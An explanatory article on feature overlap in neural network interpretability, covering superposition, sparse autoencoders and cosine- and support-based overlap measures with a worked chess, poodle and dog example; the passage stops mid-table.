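# Feature overlap as a proxy for interpretability, and how to measure it in learned representations

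## What feature overlap is and why it is thought to make features harder to understand

Feature overlap is the extent to which properties represented by a neural network share a direction in the network's internal activity, a set of inputs, a set of neurons, or a verbal description. The term is used mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a trained network has learned by studying its internal parts. Researchers in this field commonly treat low overlap as a good sign. Some penalise overlap during training, some report it as a measure of quality, and many see a drop in it as progress towards networks that people can understand.

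Whether people understand low-overlap features better is an empirical question. The answer may depend on the kind of overlap and on what someone wants to understand, so researchers need to specify both before any evidence can help answer it.

### Representations, neurons and features

When a network processes a sentence or an image, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. The list is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Geometrically, it is a point in a space with one dimension for each entry, and a neuron is one entry, or one axis of the space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word "neuron" only for layers in which something makes the axes special, such as a function applied to each entry separately. In other layers the axes are arbitrary, because one could transform the whole space, undo the transformation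 in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with different axes.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a text is in French or that a picture contains a dog. The usual model gives each feature a direction in the activation space and a strength on each input, and treats the activations $h$ as a weighted sum:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. This is a hypothesis about networks. A good deal of evidence supports it, though some representations probably do not fit it.

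The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, as a concept that humans understand, or as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They chose the third definition, partly because a network might use a property that nobody yet understands, such as a chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. The second definition makes features understandable however much they overlap, so adopting it settles part of the question of whether overlap makes features harder to understand.

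### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The idea that a network can spread one concept over many units dates to Geoffrey Hinton's work of 1986, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In the 2010s, researchers who inspected neurons by hand found some with clear roles, such as tracking quotation marks or line length. They also found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as vision-model neurons that fire for both poetry and dice. A neuron that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic.

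The superposition hypothesis, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions. An $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of directions that can be *almost* perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with $n$. Storing features along these directions causes interference, in which a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two sparse features are rarely active together.

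Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

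If features do not line up with neurons, someone has to find their directions by other means. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ by adding up feature directions in those proportions. In the form given by *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), training minimises the average of

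$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The decoder's directions form a dictionary, usually with more directions than the space has dimensions. Each entry is an estimate and may not match anything the network uses. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, puts the usual number of entries at between a hundred thousand and ten million per model, far more than anyone can inspect by hand. This is the appeal of a proxy, a quantity that takes little compute to calculate from the dictionary and might stand in for human understanding.

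### Chess, poodle and dog

An invented example illustrates the different kinds of overlap. A layer with two neurons represents three features, and the dataset is ten short texts. Each feature's direction has length 1, and each feature has strength 1 wherever it fires.

| Feature | Direction | Texts on which it fires |
|---|---|---|
| chess | (1, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| poodle | (0, 1) | 5, 6 |
| dog | (0.6, 0.8) | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

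Text 4 mentions both a game of chess and a dog. Texts 9 and 10 mention neither chess nor any dog.

Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. The chess and poodle directions are at right angles, and the dog direction lies between them, about 53 degrees from chess and 37 degrees from poodle. Chess and dog are unrelated, and their directions overlap only because the plane has no room for a third perpendicular direction. Poodle and dog overlap because their meanings are related. Every poodle is a dog, so the dog feature is active whenever the poodle feature is.

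Projecting the activations onto the dog feature's direction shows the difference. Text 1 has activations of (1, 0) and a dog reading of 0.6, which is noise because the text contains no dog. Text 5 has activations of (0.6, 1.8) and a dog reading of 1.8, of which 0.8 comes from poodle. This contribution correctly raises the reading, since a poodle is evidence of a dog.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call helpful overlap constructive interference, and they found it in networks trained on real text. Their networks compressed records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. With 200 dimensions, the words' directions formed clusters by topic, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, then returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the same setting, "December" helped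 the network reconstruct "Christmas". In a smaller experiment with twelve correlated features, the directions became perpendicular once the network had twelve dimensions, so correlation alone does not make directions overlap. Related features move closer together when dimensions are scarce or large weights are penalized, because sharing a direction then saves dimensions or reduces weights.

A single measure of directional overlap combines overlap between unrelated concepts, such as chess and dog, with overlap between related ones, such as poodle and dog. Reducing it may remove noise or may erase a true relation between concepts, and the measure alone does not distinguish the two.

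### Four kinds of overlap

Directional overlap is how far two feature directions are from perpendicular. Support overlap refers to the places where both features are non-zero. Here those places are texts, but in other work they may be image regions or neurons, so a claim about support has to specify which. Neuron overlap refers to the neurons that carry both features. Description overlap is how similar the features' verbal descriptions are. The results for the example follow.

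| Kind of overlap | Chess and poodle | Chess and dog | Poodle and dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional (angle) | 90° | 53° | 37° |
| Support (shared texts) | none | text 4 | texts 5 and 6 |
| Neuron (shared neurons) | none | the first | the second |
| Description | unrelated | unrelated | closely related |

The rows roughly agree, which is one reason people treat the four as the same thing. But one row can easily change while the others stay the same. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves chess to (0.71, 0.71) and poodle to (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons then carry both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses this rotation to show that whether neurons are polysemantic depends on the choice of axes, while the angle between two features does not. Similarly, adding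 twenty texts about dogs at chess tournaments sharply increases the support overlap between chess and dog without changing the directions. If an annotator labels both poodle and dog "dogs", only the descriptions change.

Careful annotators also give different features the same label. McCann reanalysed 722 SAE features that human experts had annotated and found that the experts had used only 235 distinct labels, with 82.1% of the features sharing a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. McCann calls the sharing of one label by several features descriptive collision, and contrasts it with polysemanticity, in which one feature has several meanings. The figures overstate the redundancy of any one dictionary, because the features came from two language models and many layers. More than half of the reused labels spanned several layers, and some repetition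 of concepts across layers is to be expected. Still, a reader who sees only a shared label cannot tell which feature it refers to, even if it accurately predicts when each of them fires.

Writers often switch from one kind of overlap to another without saying so. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that many researchers and grantmakers treat superposition, which concerns directions, and polysemanticity, which concerns neurons, as the same thing. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) make the switch explicitly. They acknowledge that neurons can be polysemantic even when features are perpendicular, but say that for brevity they will use "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition. Their abstract suggests that the networks in question may be more interpretable, based on the geometry of toy models and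 not on tests with human readers.

Other work treats overlap in direction as a sign of overlap in meaning. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a training penalty that pushes features towards perpendicular directions to discourage semantic redundancy, such as several features for "dog". Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) use a related penalty in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*. They found that the explanations of their features became less alike, which they call "a desirable property for interpretability". A language model wrote those explanations, and another model measured their similarity. The finding links overlap in direction to overlap in descriptions, but the further link to interpretability is the researchers' own judgment.

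Lower overlap is also considered more interpretable outside SAE research. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explainable AI, describes two kinds of overlap in models made of if-then rules. One is the number of inputs that several rules cover, which amounts to support overlap. The other is the number of rules with the same or similar conditions, which is closer to description overlap. The review prefers less of both, on the grounds that lower overlap "enhances interpretability".

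### Three claims inside one assumption

"Less overlap means more interpretable" can mean three things, each of which can be true while the others are false. The single-feature claim is that a feature is easier for a person to understand if it overlaps less with others. The whole-dictionary claim is that a dictionary with less overlap is easier to understand as a whole. The editing claim is that a feature is easier to change without side effects if it overlaps less with others.

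In a rule-based model, each rule can be easy to read even when the model's predictions are hard to follow. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) includes an experiment with three methods that predict by adding up the effects of short rules, refitted on five datasets. Several rules often fire on the same case, sometimes with opposite effects and sometimes as nested versions of one another with slightly different thresholds. A reviewer who wants to reconstruct one prediction has to work through all of them. So overlap may not make a single rule harder to understand, but it plausibly makes the whole set harder to understand. The experiment does not confirm that second effect, because it counted overlaps between rules, and the mental effort is only inferred from those counts.

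The claim about editing hardly depends on whether a person can understand the features. Miller and colleagues calculate that adding $\alpha$ to the strength of one feature shifts the reading of every other feature by $\alpha$ times the inner product of the two directions. In the example, raising chess by 1 raises the dog reading by 0.6 and leaves the poodle reading unchanged. This arithmetic holds equally well for features that nobody can name, but only experiments can show how far the network's behaviour follows it. It is also unclear what counts as a side effect. Raising poodle by 1 raises the dog reading by 0.8, but someone who wanted more poodles in a text would presumably accept more dogs.

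### From superposition to unreadable neurons

The standard argument that overlap harms understanding concerns individual neurons. A network stores more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must carry several features. A neuron that carries several unrelated features has no short description. This prevents us from explaining the network by describing its neurons one at a time and then tracing how they connect. On this argument, superposition makes networks hard to understand, and reducing it should help.

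A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several features. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways to get them without it, such as when features have orthogonal directions that are rotated away from the neuron axes. Its author still suspects that superposition causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity seen in practice.

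Some evidence suggests that mixed neurons are hard to describe. The same essay cites a project in which the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. This result doesn't show that mixing caused the failures, because some neurons seem to have no meaningful pattern at all. It also measures how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activity, not how well a person understands what the neuron does.

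In the first sentence of the abstract of *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues write that polysemanticity "makes interpretability much more challenging". They assume this and do not test it with people, as their work consists of mathematics and small training runs. The claim is very likely true of neurons, because a person who sees a neuron fire for both poetry and dice will struggle to say what it is for.

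The weak point is the later move from neurons to features. Superposition makes neurons hard to read, but a researcher who uses an SAE no longer reads them. If overlap between dictionary entries makes the entries themselves hard to understand, it must do so through some other mechanism, and the literature suggests two.

One is leakage, in which interference adds spurious activity to a feature's measured strength, as Chaudhari and colleagues point out. Someone who tried to learn what the dog feature means by looking at every text with a dog reading above zero would also find texts 1 to 3, which are about chess. Leakage can often be removed, though. Subtracting 0.6 from every dog reading and setting negative results to zero makes the feature fire only on texts 4 to 8. The reader then sees a clean set of dog texts, even though the directions overlap exactly as before. The drawback is that the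 strength on texts 7 and 8 shrinks from 1 to 0.4.

The other mechanism is blending, in which an SAE learns entries that are mixtures of the network's features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that this happens in toy models with known features when the SAE uses too many or too few features at a time. Entries then contain pieces of the same correlated features, so they point in more similar directions. The average overlap between entries was lowest when the number of active features was correct. Here overlap is a symptom of a badly learned dictionary, and it matters for human understanding only if mixtures are harder to understand than the features they combine.

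Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, state that premise openly and call it a "simple assumption": the true features are more interpretable than linear combinations of them. Their illustration is that a neuron selective for elephants is more interpretable than one that responds to both elephants and balls. Formally, they suppose a function $I$ that gives every neuron or feature a score between 0 (uninterpretable) and 1. True features score 1 by definition. For two different true features $g_i$ and $g_j$ and weights $a$ and $b$, the premise is

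$$I(a\,g_i + b\,g_j) < 1$$

which makes sense only if both weights are non-zero. The score of a whole population is the average over its members. Almost any linear mixing of the true features therefore lowers it, and merely reordering them does not.

Klindt and colleagues need the premise because nobody knows the true features of real data. They propose to use interpretability as a sign that a method has recovered those features. A researcher who then uses low overlap as a sign of interpretability is relying on two proxies, since low overlap stands in for interpretability, which itself stands in for truth.

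The elephant case is persuasive because elephants and balls are unrelated. Most people might consider a blend of poodle, terrier and spaniel a good dog feature, but under the premise it would still score below 1. The inequality also doesn't specify how far below 1 a blend scores, so it holds both for an elephant neuron with a trace of ball and for an equal mixture of the two. More importantly for feature overlap, the premise is about mixtures and places no condition on the angle between true features. If poodle and dog are both true features, each scores 1 whether their directions are 37 or 90 degrees apart.

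## Measuring overlap between feature directions

Directional overlap takes little effort to measure, because the calculation needs only the dictionary and no texts or readers. It has four steps:

1. Scale every direction to length 1.
2. Take the cosine of the angle between every pair of directions.
3. Reduce those cosines to one number.
4. Compare that number with a baseline, such as what random directions would give.

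The first two steps are routine. The choice of summary and baseline largely decides what the result means.

### From directions to cosines

For directions of length 1, the cosine is their inner product. It is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the example, the cosine is 0 for chess and poodle, 0.6 for chess and dog, and 0.8 for poodle and dog.

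Most summaries then drop the sign by taking absolute values or squares, so two features that point in opposite directions count as overlapping completely, like two copies of one feature. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks tended to place two features in opposite directions when the features never occurred together. This arrangement can work well because each feature gives a negative reading along the other's direction, and the network can set negative readings to zero. Someone looking for duplicates should therefore count only positive cosines.

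Dictionary size is a practical obstacle to measuring overlap. A dictionary with 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs, and the full table of cosines takes up 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) computes the table in blocks. Miller and colleagues instead measured overlap on random subsets of 1,024 features that fire at least once. Sampling works for estimating average overlap but misses most close pairs. If each of the 65,536 features had one near-duplicate, a random sample of 1,024 would contain both members of only about eight pairs. Finding a sampled feature's close neighbours requires comparing it with the whole dictionary.

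### Five summaries

Let $N$ be the number of features, $n$ the number of dimensions, and $c_{ij}$ the cosine between features $i$ and $j$.

The maximum cosine, $\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |c_{ij}|$, describes the closest pair. The mean squared cosine averages $c_{ij}^2$ over all pairs. Its square root, the root-mean-square cosine, is easier to read because it is on the same scale as a cosine. The mean absolute cosine, which *Sparse but Wrong* calls $c_{\text{dec}}$, averages $|c_{ij}|$ over all pairs of decoder directions.

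The mean nearest-neighbour cosine comes from SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data with known true features. It takes each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature and averages the results:

$$\rho_{\text{mm}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \neq i} |c_{ij}|$$

Elhage and colleagues' measure, dimensionality, gives each feature its own value. For directions of length 1 it is

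$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}^2}$$

A feature that is perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1, meaning it has a dimension to itself. Two features that point in opposite directions and are perpendicular to all other features have a dimensionality of 1/2 each. The original formula also allows for directions of different lengths, so a feature the network has not stored has a dimensionality of 0.

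The example gives these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cosine | largest of 0, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean squared cosine | (0 + 0.36 + 0.64) / 3 | 0.333 |
| Mean absolute cosine | (0 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.467 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.733 |
| Dimensionality of chess | 1 / (1 + 0 + 0.36) | 0.735 |
| Dimensionality of poodle | 1 / (1 + 0 + 0.64) | 0.610 |
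| Dimensionality of dog | 1 / (1 + 0.36 + 0.64) | 0.5 |

The four dictionary-wide measures give values from 0.333 to 0.8 for the same three directions, so an overlap figure can't be interpreted without knowing which measure was used. The dimensionalities add up to 1.85. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, the dimensionalities of efficiently packed features added up to the number of dimensions, which is 2 here.

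### The lowest overlap that geometry allows

The Welch bound gives the least overlap possible when a dictionary has more directions than dimensions. For $N$ directions of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself, add up to at least $N^2/n$. The self-pairs contribute exactly $N$. Subtracting them and dividing by the remaining $N(N-1)$ pairs gives

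$$\text{mean squared cosine} \;\geq\; \frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}$$

For three directions in a plane, the minimum mean squared cosine between pairs is 0.25. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart reach it, since every cosine is −0.5. The maximum absolute cosine cannot be smaller than the root-mean-square cosine, so it is at least 0.5 for any three features in a plane.

Random directions provide a second baseline. Their expected mean squared cosine is $1/n$ in $n$ dimensions, or 0.5 in a plane. The example's value of 0.333 is below this baseline but above the geometric minimum.

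### Why averages say little in large dictionaries

The two baselines converge as a dictionary grows. The language model Gemma 2 2B has activations with 2,304 dimensions, and researchers have trained SAEs on it with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 entries. The formulas give these values:

| Entries | Lowest possible root-mean-square cosine | Root-mean-square cosine of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.0138 | 0.0208 |
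| 16,384 | 0.0193 | 0.0208 |
| 65,536 | 0.0205 | 0.0208 |

At the largest size, a perfectly spread dictionary and a random one differ by less than 2%. A low average overlap therefore doesn't show that a dictionary is well spread, because random directions also have a low average.

Averages can also hide a great deal of duplication. Suppose that each of the 65,536 features has one near-duplicate, with a cosine of 0.9, and that the directions are otherwise random. Half of the dictionary is then nearly redundant, yet three of the five measures hardly change:

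| Measure | Random directions | With near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square cosine | 0.0208 | 0.0211 |
| Mean absolute cosine | 0.0166 | 0.0166 |
| Dimensionality of a typical feature | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | about 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Maximum cosine | about 0.13 | 0.9 |

The duplicates account for only 32,768 of the 2.1 billion pairs, so they barely change any average over pairs. They also have little effect on dimensionality, which sums a feature's squared cosines with all the others. Those squared cosines are tiny, but they add up to about 28, compared with 0.81 from the duplicate. The maximum does rise, but it would also reach 0.9 if the dictionary had only one pair of duplicates. Of the five measures, only the mean nearest-neighbour cosine shows how common close neighbours are.

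The mean nearest-neighbour cosine also needs a baseline. In the standard SynthSAEBench dataset, which has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.15, roughly what the same number of random directions would give. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have a similar value if it stored a billion features.

Another way to measure overlap is to count the pairs of directions that are close. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted pairs of decoder directions with a cosine above 0.7 in more than 600 SAEs, and checked thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions would practically never be this close, so the count needs no correction for random overlap.

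Close pairs were concentrated among the dominant features, which account for the largest share of total activity. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many close partners as the average active feature. An average that weights every feature equally therefore understates the overlap a reader is likely to encounter, because dominant features appear most often in explanations of what the network is doing.

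### When overlap makes a reading ambiguous

When feature directions overlap, it can be unclear from the activations which features are present. In the example, poodle and dog together give text 5 its activations of (0.6, 1.8). But chess at strength 0.6 and poodle at strength 1.8 would produce the same activations, so we cannot tell from the two neurons alone whether the text involves dogs in general or chess.

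A theorem from the study of sparse representations, which Miller and colleagues restate, says when this cannot happen. If a set of at most $K$ active features produces some activations, no other set of at most $K$ features produces the same ones as long as

$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the maximum cosine. The proof is short. If two such sets gave the same activations, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most $2K$ directions that adds up to zero. Take the direction with the largest coefficient in this combination. The others have to cancel it, and each can cancel at most a fraction $\mu$ of it, so there must be at least $1/\mu$ others. The combination then has at least $1 + 1/\mu$ members, which is impossible if $2K$ is smaller than that.

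In the example, $\mu$ is 0.8 and the limit is 1.125, so the theorem covers only one active feature at a time. The limit is also low for large dictionaries. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that $\mu$ is at least 0.0205, so the theorem can cover at most 24 active features. If the directions are random, $\mu$ is about 0.13 and the theorem covers at most four. If even one pair has a cosine of 0.7, the theorem covers only one active feature.

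Miller and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their overlap penalty, in an SAE with 20 active features. With that many, the theorem would require a maximum cosine below 0.026, barely above the geometric minimum. Their penalty also acts on the sum of squared cosines, which can fall a long way while one close pair keeps the maximum high.

The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, so even when its condition fails, most combinations of active features in a large dictionary might still have only one reading. A unique reading also isn't necessarily understandable, because the theorem would hold just as well for a dictionary of perpendicular directions that mean nothing to anyone.

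### Using average overlap to choose the number of active features

Average overlap is still useful when a fault affects most of the dictionary at once. Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its L0, the average number of features active on an input. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, but *Sparse but Wrong* shows that this can favour the wrong dictionary. Its main toy model has 50 perpendicular true features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. When restricted to five active features, an SAE with blended entries had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary.

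The blending appears in the cosines. Suppose that the true features are perpendicular and that each entry contains some amount $\gamma$ of one common feature $g$:

$$w_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\,f_i + \gamma_i\, g$$

The cosine between entries $i$ and $j$ is then $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, when it should be zero. If $\gamma$ were 0.3 throughout a large dictionary, every pair's cosine would rise by 0.09, several times the average for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Blending therefore raises the average cosine noticeably because it changes nearly every pair, whereas near-duplicates change only one pair per feature and barely affect the average.

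In this toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and the minimum stayed roughly in place when the researchers represented the 50 features in only 40 dimensions. When they trained SAEs with only 25 dictionary entries, the minimum was at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent ones. Those SAEs still blended features at the minimum because they had too few entries. So the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ identifies the best L0 for a given width, but the dictionary may still be poor at that L0.

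The results for language models are less sharp. They come from SAEs with 32,768 entries trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at a range of L0 values. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the curve for layer 5 of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range, apart from a steep rise at low L0. In both models, the curve rose steeply once L0 fell just below about 200 active features. Performance on sparse probing, which tests whether a handful of features is enough to detect a labelled concept, also peaked near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is too low by this standard.

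*Sparse but Wrong* recommends $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values of L0, alongside other tests where they exist. This is a reasonable limit. The probing results suggest that dictionary entries match human labels better near the elbow of the curve, but the experiments did not involve people interpreting features. In the toy models, true features overlap only because dimensions are scarce, whereas real networks may give related features, such as poodle and dog, similar directions. In that case, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one.

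### Decoder or encoder directions

The dictionary contains decoder directions, but each SAE feature also has an encoder direction. The encoder direction, together with a threshold or a competition between features, determines when the feature fires. The measures above can be applied to either direction, and the results can differ completely.

Suppose a dictionary contains only two features, poodle and dog, with decoder directions (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between these directions is 0.8. Each feature can be read without interference from the other only if its encoder direction is perpendicular to the other's decoder direction. The encoder directions (−1.33, 1) for poodle and (1.67, 0) for dog meet this condition, and their cosine is −0.8. Each encoder direction has a cosine of only 0.6 with its own feature's decoder direction.

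Trained SAEs show the same pattern. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average cosine of 0.57 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, with lower values for features with a close neighbour. The cosine also varies between models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average of about 0.8 for public SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values for public SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B.

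Zhang and Wang give two reasons for comparing decoder directions rather than encoder directions. First, a network's activations cluster around a common average direction. A feature whose encoder direction is close to that average would fire on almost every input, so training pushes encoder directions to be nearly perpendicular to it. As a result, they don't reliably line up with the concepts they detect. Second, two features with nearly the same encoder direction would fire on the same inputs, so the SAE could merge them at no loss and use fewer active features. Training therefore already discourages duplicate encoder directions, but nothing in the usual objective discourages duplicate decoder directions.

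The second argument is weaker than it looks, because two features with the same encoder direction can have different thresholds and so fire on different inputs. Zhang and Wang also report that pairs of features with higher decoder cosine similarity tended to have more similar written explanations (rank correlation 0.42). This is some direct evidence for using the decoder as a measure of meaning, though a correlation of that size leaves many exceptions.

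One exception is a pair of features from an SAE with about 65,000 entries, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but their encoder cosine is only 0.21. In the sample, the first fired 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together seven times. Adding either decoder direction to the network's activations had a similar effect on its output. Judged by decoder overlap, the two features are nearly redundant, but a person who looked at where they fire would see two different features.

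*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a dictionary entry's decoder direction can closely match a true feature even if the entry almost never fires for that feature, because other entries activate instead. A high cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that the entry is used to represent the feature.

Whether to compare encoder or decoder directions depends on the claim. For editing, the decoder direction matters most, because an edit adds it to the activations. Human understanding is harder to assess, because people usually learn what a feature means from the inputs that activate it, and the encoder determines which inputs those are. A decoder-based measure can therefore miss differences that a person would notice. It makes sense to report both, with decoder cosines as the main figure where comparison with other work matters.

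### Dictionary width and random seed

Overlap figures also depend on the size of the SAE's dictionary. A larger dictionary has a higher minimum overlap and, by chance alone, slightly closer nearest neighbours. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the average overlap with the nearest neighbour rises from about 0.08 at 4,096 entries to about 0.09 at 65,536. Training can increase overlap further, because a general feature in a small dictionary often splits into several specific ones in a larger dictionary, such as features for different dog breeds, and these are likely to point in similar directions. Comparisons between SAEs of different sizes should therefore use a separate baseline for each. Even then, a higher number of close pairs may just reflect finer distinctions.

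The random seed, which sets the starting weights, also affects which features an SAE learns. Zhang and Wang cite a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. A claim that a particular feature has low overlap may therefore hold for only one training run. Average overlap across the whole dictionary can be more stable because it does not require the same features to reappear.

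Researchers usually compare two dictionaries by computing the cosine between each feature in one and each feature in the other, then finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to score an SAE against known true features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched a public SAE with one trained on text from a specific domain, once using decoder directions and once using encoder directions. Most features with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match, but a smaller group had different matches in the two cases. Duplicate features distort one-to-one matching scores, because two copies of a feature cannot both match the same feature in the other dictionary.

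According to Zhang and Wang, Patrick Leask and colleagues found evidence that SAEs do not find a unique or complete set of features, and that the features they find can be broken down further. Among other tools, they used a meta-SAE, a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first. Miller and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a smaller set of features can rebuild those directions. If a poodle feature is partly made of a more general dog component, its direction will overlap with those of other breeds that contain the same component. A high cosine between two breed features would then reflect a shared component, and a reader might still find both features clear.

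## Measuring support size and shared firing

Whether two features fire together depends on their supports and can't be determined from the cosine between their directions. Measuring support requires deciding what counts as a place and how strong a feature must be to count as present there.

### Inputs, regions, neurons and active features

A table of feature activations has one row for each input and one column for each feature. Each column shows which inputs a feature fires on (texts 1 to 4 for chess), and each row shows which features fire on an input (poodle and dog for text 5). Vision researchers often divide an image into patches and record each feature's strength on each patch, so a feature also has a support within a single image. The weights of a feature's direction show which neurons carry it. A "sparse" feature may fire on few inputs, cover a small part of each image, or use few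 neurons, and none of these implies the others.

Larger units of text produce more shared firing. If texts 1 to 5 of the example form one chapter and texts 6 to 10 another, chess and poodle both occur in the first chapter, although no text contains both. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) records which features occur in each sentence of a textbook, then uses this to determine which occur in each paragraph, subchapter and chapter.

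### The threshold

Suppose we again read the example's features by projecting the activations onto each direction, so that interference adds to the readings. The supports of chess and dog then depend on the reading above which a feature counts as active:

| Threshold | Chess | Dog | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | texts 1–8 | texts 1–8 | 8 texts |
| 0.9 | texts 1–4 | texts 4–8 | 1 text |
| 1.2 | text 4 | texts 4–6 | 1 text |

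With a threshold of 0, interference makes the measured supports identical, so directional overlap appears as support overlap. A threshold of 0.9 recovers the true supports. At 1.2, each feature counts as active only where another feature adds to its reading.

This problem affects SAE strengths less, because the encoder already sets weak readings to zero. Researchers still use different thresholds for counting a feature as active. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) counts a feature as active on every input where its strength is above zero. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) requires a strength above the feature's own average in the training data, which removes many weak activations. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs* also sets a separate threshold for each feature.

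### Four measures of support size

A feature's firing rate is the share of inputs on which it fires. It is 0.4 for chess, 0.2 for poodle and 0.5 for dog. L0, the number of features active on an input, averages 1.1 in the example. The average L0 always equals the sum of the firing rates, so an SAE with 65,536 features and an average L0 of 100 has an average firing rate of about 0.15%.

Papers report L0 in incompatible ways. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of active features, which is about 20 in most of its SAEs. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of strengths that are non-zero, so 100 active features out of 12,288 appear as 0.0081. Filus and Pokuciński give the share that are zero, so their sparsest SAEs have values near 1.

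Both L0 and the firing rate treat a barely active feature like a strongly active one. The participation ratio takes strength into account. For a list of values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$\text{PR}(x) = \frac{\left(\sum_i |x_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

If $k$ values are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is $k$. In other cases it gives an effective number, which need not be whole. The Hoyer measure uses the same sums but puts the result on a scale from 0 (all values equal) to 1 (a single non-zero value):

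$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{\text{PR}(x)}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

For (2, 2, 0, 0), the values add up to 4 and their squares to 8. The participation ratio is 16/8 = 2, and the Hoyer measure is (2 − 1.414)/(2 − 1) = 0.586. Other lists compare as follows:

| Values | Non-zero values | Participation ratio | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|
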